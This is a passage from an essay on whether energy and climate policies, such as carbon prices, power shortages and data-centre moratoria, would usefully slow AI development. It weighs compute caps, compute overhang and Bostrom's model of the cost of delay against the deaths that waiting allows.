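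A slowdown lengthens the window only if it is in force while AI passes through it, which is why Calero prefers adjustable limits to a pause. The hard cap on each company's research compute is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as loss of control, and the progressive tax below it is for harms that grow more gradually. The cap on single training runs stops a company from putting its whole research allowance into one enormous model. Companies that show they can manage faster progress safely would get a higher research cap, which gives them a commercial reason to do safety work.

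Regulators would tighten these limits in response to evidence of danger, such as worrying results in safety tests, a sharp rise in how much AI multiplies researchers' output, or a growing share of compute going to a company's own AI researchers. Because officials may be slow to react, Calero suggests some limits could take effect automatically when a metric crosses a threshold.

Most energy policies work more like the early pause. New York's one-year halt would delay both the start and the end of the window by the same few days, so it wouldn't make the window longer. A lasting power shortage would add more time because it slows every stage. If it cut the growth rate of compute by a tenth, a twelve-month window would last a little over thirteen months. But if AI began to improve itself rapidly on chips that developers already had, a limit on new power plants would hardly slow it, while a cap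 on research compute would apply immediately.

One advantage of an accidental slowdown, such as a lasting power shortage, is that it would already be in force, whereas Calero's approach depends on somebody recognising the window in time. Calero admits that people may be unsure even when they are inside it. Calero also accepts that a complete pause could be better if there were no good warning signs, or if the necessary preparation took so long that no gradual slowdown could provide enough time.

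More time inside the window isn't always good either, because it gives thieves longer to steal a powerful model and other developers longer to build their own. If nobody uses the time to prepare, the delay could do more harm than good.

### Time at each stage

Calero's slowdown can end once people have prepared enough. Carlsmith, writing in March 2026, doubts that one large pause would be enough. He expects each new level of capability to need its own safety work, and would have regulators set conditions for moving from each level to the next.

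Each stage still takes time when AI does most of the work. Suppose AI makes both safety research and capability research ten times faster. A stage that used to last a year now takes about five weeks, and researchers get a year's worth of safety work done in that time. Automation therefore gives safety work no advantage, and in practice safety work could fall behind, because people still have to read the results and decide whether to trust them.

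Rivals limit how long a developer can stay at any stage of development. A company that is ahead can slow down near the end and use its lead for safety work until the others catch up. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends on its own.

An energy policy that affects only the leader would shorten such a pause. Imagine an American company that is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival and would use all six months for safety work at the end. If power shortages at home delay it by two months, it has only four left for that work. The rival still arrives on the same date, so the world gains no time overall and loses two months at the end, when time is most valuable. Carlsmith and Calero both want restraints that bind everyone who could otherwise catch up, and few energy policies do that.

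### Safety work needs compute too

The analysis so far has assumed that the delay doesn't slow safety research, but a shortage of compute would slow safety researchers' experiments too. If ten times the experiment compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort, as in the extension of the AI Futures Model, losing a tenth of all research compute reduces research effort by 4%, and losing half reduces it by 24%.

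Suppose AI would normally reach some milestone in 12 months. The table shows how many months' worth of safety work, at the normal pace, people would do before the milestone if it were delayed. A value above 12 means the delay leads to more safety work.

| Research compute lost | Safety work needs no compute | Safety work depends on compute as much as AI research does | Safety work falls in proportion to compute |
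|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.0 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 20.6 | 15.6 | 10.3 |

The first column applies to lawmaking, training and most theory. The second applies to experiments on models, which get only about half the benefit of a small delay. The last applies to automated safety research, where halving the number of chips halves the number of researchers. The chip shortage then results in less safety work than if there had been no delay.

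The figures in the last column apply if people still do much of the capabilities research. If AI has taken over that work too, capabilities research slows in the same proportion as safety research, and the total is exactly 12. In that case, the delay doesn't leave anyone better prepared for the milestone.

The table also assumes that a developer cuts everything equally. A developer could instead protect its safety team, or cut safety experiments first because they bring in no revenue. Carlsmith argues that anyone who slows AI to make room for automated safety research has to give that research enough compute to run the AI researchers and access to sufficiently capable models. A carbon price does not provide that compute or access. Lawmakers could exempt safety research from a moratorium, as New York does for some academic work, but a company might then describe much of its ordinary research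 as safety research.

### Would chips pile up?

Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause could end in a dangerous jump in the computing power used to train AI. Most proposals for a pause restricted the training of large models but not chip development. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. If the pause ended suddenly, developers could use all the extra computing power at once, leaving people little time to notice and correct problems.

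This compute overhang is much smaller after a short halt. At the same rate, a year of chip improvements gives developers 32% more computing power for their money, equal to less than four months of recent growth in the chip supply. After a year-long halt, unused chips would be the larger danger.

Whether chips pile up depends on what is slowing developers down. Suppose data centres got no additional power for a year, while factories kept making enough chips to multiply the world's compute by 2.5. Owners could replace some older, less efficient chips with new ones. Running all the rest of the new chips as soon as the shortage ended would take almost 80% more electricity, or about 24 gigawatts on top of the 30 available in late 2025. Power companies can't deliver that much at once because they open plants and lines one at a time, so a power shortage usually ends slowly.

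A ban on buildings is more likely to end in a jump in compute. Developers could spend the time arranging power plants and grid connections, and order chips to arrive when the ban ended, which would be easiest if they knew the date. If they didn't, they would probably cancel orders, because a stored chip loses value as better ones appear. Chip factories would then sit idle instead of building up a stockpile, and compute would recover only as fast as they could make new chips.

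Calero gives two more reasons why an overhang might stay small. Chipmakers improve their chips partly by making and selling many of them, so several years of weak demand would slow that improvement. AI companies are also already so short of compute that they might still want every chip they could get during a moderate slowdown. Calero isn't confident in either reason, since both depend on how the industry responds.

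Better methods can accumulate too. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developers stopped while others kept improving methods at that pace, someone with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up in a little over two years. This is a serious problem for a ban on large training runs. In a power shortage, developers can use each new method as soon as they find it, so fewer accumulate.

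Several of Belrose's other objections don't apply to energy policy. She expected a pause to push some research to illegal laboratories that cared less about safety, and to make safety researchers seek government approval for experiments that might also improve capabilities. A carbon price doesn't give anyone a reason to hide AI research or require them to ask an energy regulator's permission to run an experiment. Critics of the 2023 proposals also feared that safety researchers would be stuck testing their ideas on GPT-4, the best model of the time, but under an energy shortage models would keep improving, though more slowly.

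Belrose's warning about relocation applies to energy policy, though the result may be less harmful. A ban on research could drive the least cautious researchers to countries without one, whereas a power shortage mostly leads companies to put their chips abroad. Those companies can keep their staff and safety rules, but they also keep their compute, so there is little delay. Energy policy avoids many of the risks of a pause mainly because it restricts AI much less.

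### When the laws would take effect

Climate laws often give companies many years to comply. For example, the 2024 American limits on new gas plants set a deadline of 2032, and Virginia's rule for its largest utility sets one of 2045. A halt on permits starts at once, but a data centre takes one to two years to build, so the halt takes at least a year to slow the growth in the world's compute.

Forecasts of dangerous AI vary much more than that. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Toby Ord told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI systems improving themselves probably won't cause explosive progress. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to settle on a date and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

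The table shows the delay to AI from a law that cuts the growth rate of compute by a tenth once it takes effect, assuming that a delay in compute delays AI by the same amount of time.

| Dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in | Law takes effect in 1 year | In 4 years | In 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.3 months | None | None |
| 6 years | 6.7 months | 2.7 months | None |
| 15 years | 19 months | 15 months | 9 months |

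If the three arrival dates are equally likely, a law that takes effect in four years would delay AI by nearly six months on average. About five-sixths of that average comes from the case in which AI is 15 years away. In that case, the safety field already has a long time to prepare, and the real delay would probably be shorter because developers would have a decade to find ways around the law.

Most of the extra time would also come early. If dangerous AI is 15 years away and the law takes effect in four, only about 1.3 of the 15 months gained fall in what would have been the last year before it arrived. The rest come earlier, when extra time is more useful for training people and building institutions than for testing the final systems.

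If AI is two years away, only measures that are already in force or take effect almost immediately can matter. Even a halt in compute growth would not have time to have its full effect. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 therefore has little reason to work on climate legislation, however much it would help the climate.

### What waiting costs

Delaying advanced AI would also mean more deaths if the technology would save lives. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. His analysis counts only the interests of people alive now.

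In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. Launching it at once then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. But people can also wait for it to become safer, and the better question is for how long. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, *p* the risk of catastrophe at launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile as long as

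*rp* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁

The left side is how much the risk falls in a year. The right side is roughly the share of people who would die that year but would have lived if a successful launch had already happened.

With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. This depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years if the rate never changes. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses 0.75%, which matches the share of people who die each year. Putting that figure into the same formula raises the best wait to about eleven years. The lower rate is more accurate for a short delay but too low for a long one, because people who are young now will be old by then. The best wait is probably between eight months and eleven years.

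Counting future generations makes a longer wait easier to justify. The main risk of waiting is then that something other than AI destroys civilisation, which Carlsmith puts at about 0.1% a year. To be worthwhile, a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight existing people get. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would easily achieve this, though several decades of delay might not. He also criticises campaigners who would pause AI until somebody proved it safe, because the other risks continue in the meantime.

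Not everyone accepts this framing. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic objects that Bostrom says medical progress without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, but never estimates how likely such progress is. But an earlier and simpler calculation, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had also found that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity.

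The same reasoning applies to the short delays that an energy policy might cause. About five million people die in a month, or 0.06% of the world's population, so a month's delay has to lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to be worth it for people alive today. If the risk is 20% and safety work removes 5% of it a year, a month's delay before AGI exists lowers it by 0.09 points, which is barely enough. If the risk is 5%, the same delay lowers it by only 0.02 points and loses more lives than it saves. If safety work removes 70% of the risk a year just after AGI exists, a month's delay at that point lowers a 20% risk by 1.9 points, about 22 times as much as the earlier delay.

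Bostrom's slogan is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it fully. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until AGI arrives. If people could choose when AGI arrived, they would do best to get it at once and wait 1.3 years before launching it. An energy policy that delayed AGI beyond five years would do harm in this scenario. If the risk started at 80% instead, they would do best to wait the full five years for AGI and then another 2.2 years before launching it.

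Bostrom notes that taxes on data centres, export controls on chips and laws against laying off workers would probably slow AI somewhat, whatever their purpose. Such a slowdown is often bad on Bostrom's assumptions, because it comes too early, but more often good on Carlsmith's, provided that safety researchers can still work and less careful developers don't catch up.

Bostrom also worries that if a pause came too early, people could decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. A carbon price carries little of this risk because nobody presents it as protection against AI. The national moratorium carries much more. If Congress halted construction partly to protect humanity, then lifted the halt two years later with no catastrophe and no obvious progress on safety, supporters of the moratorium would find it harder to get a second one.
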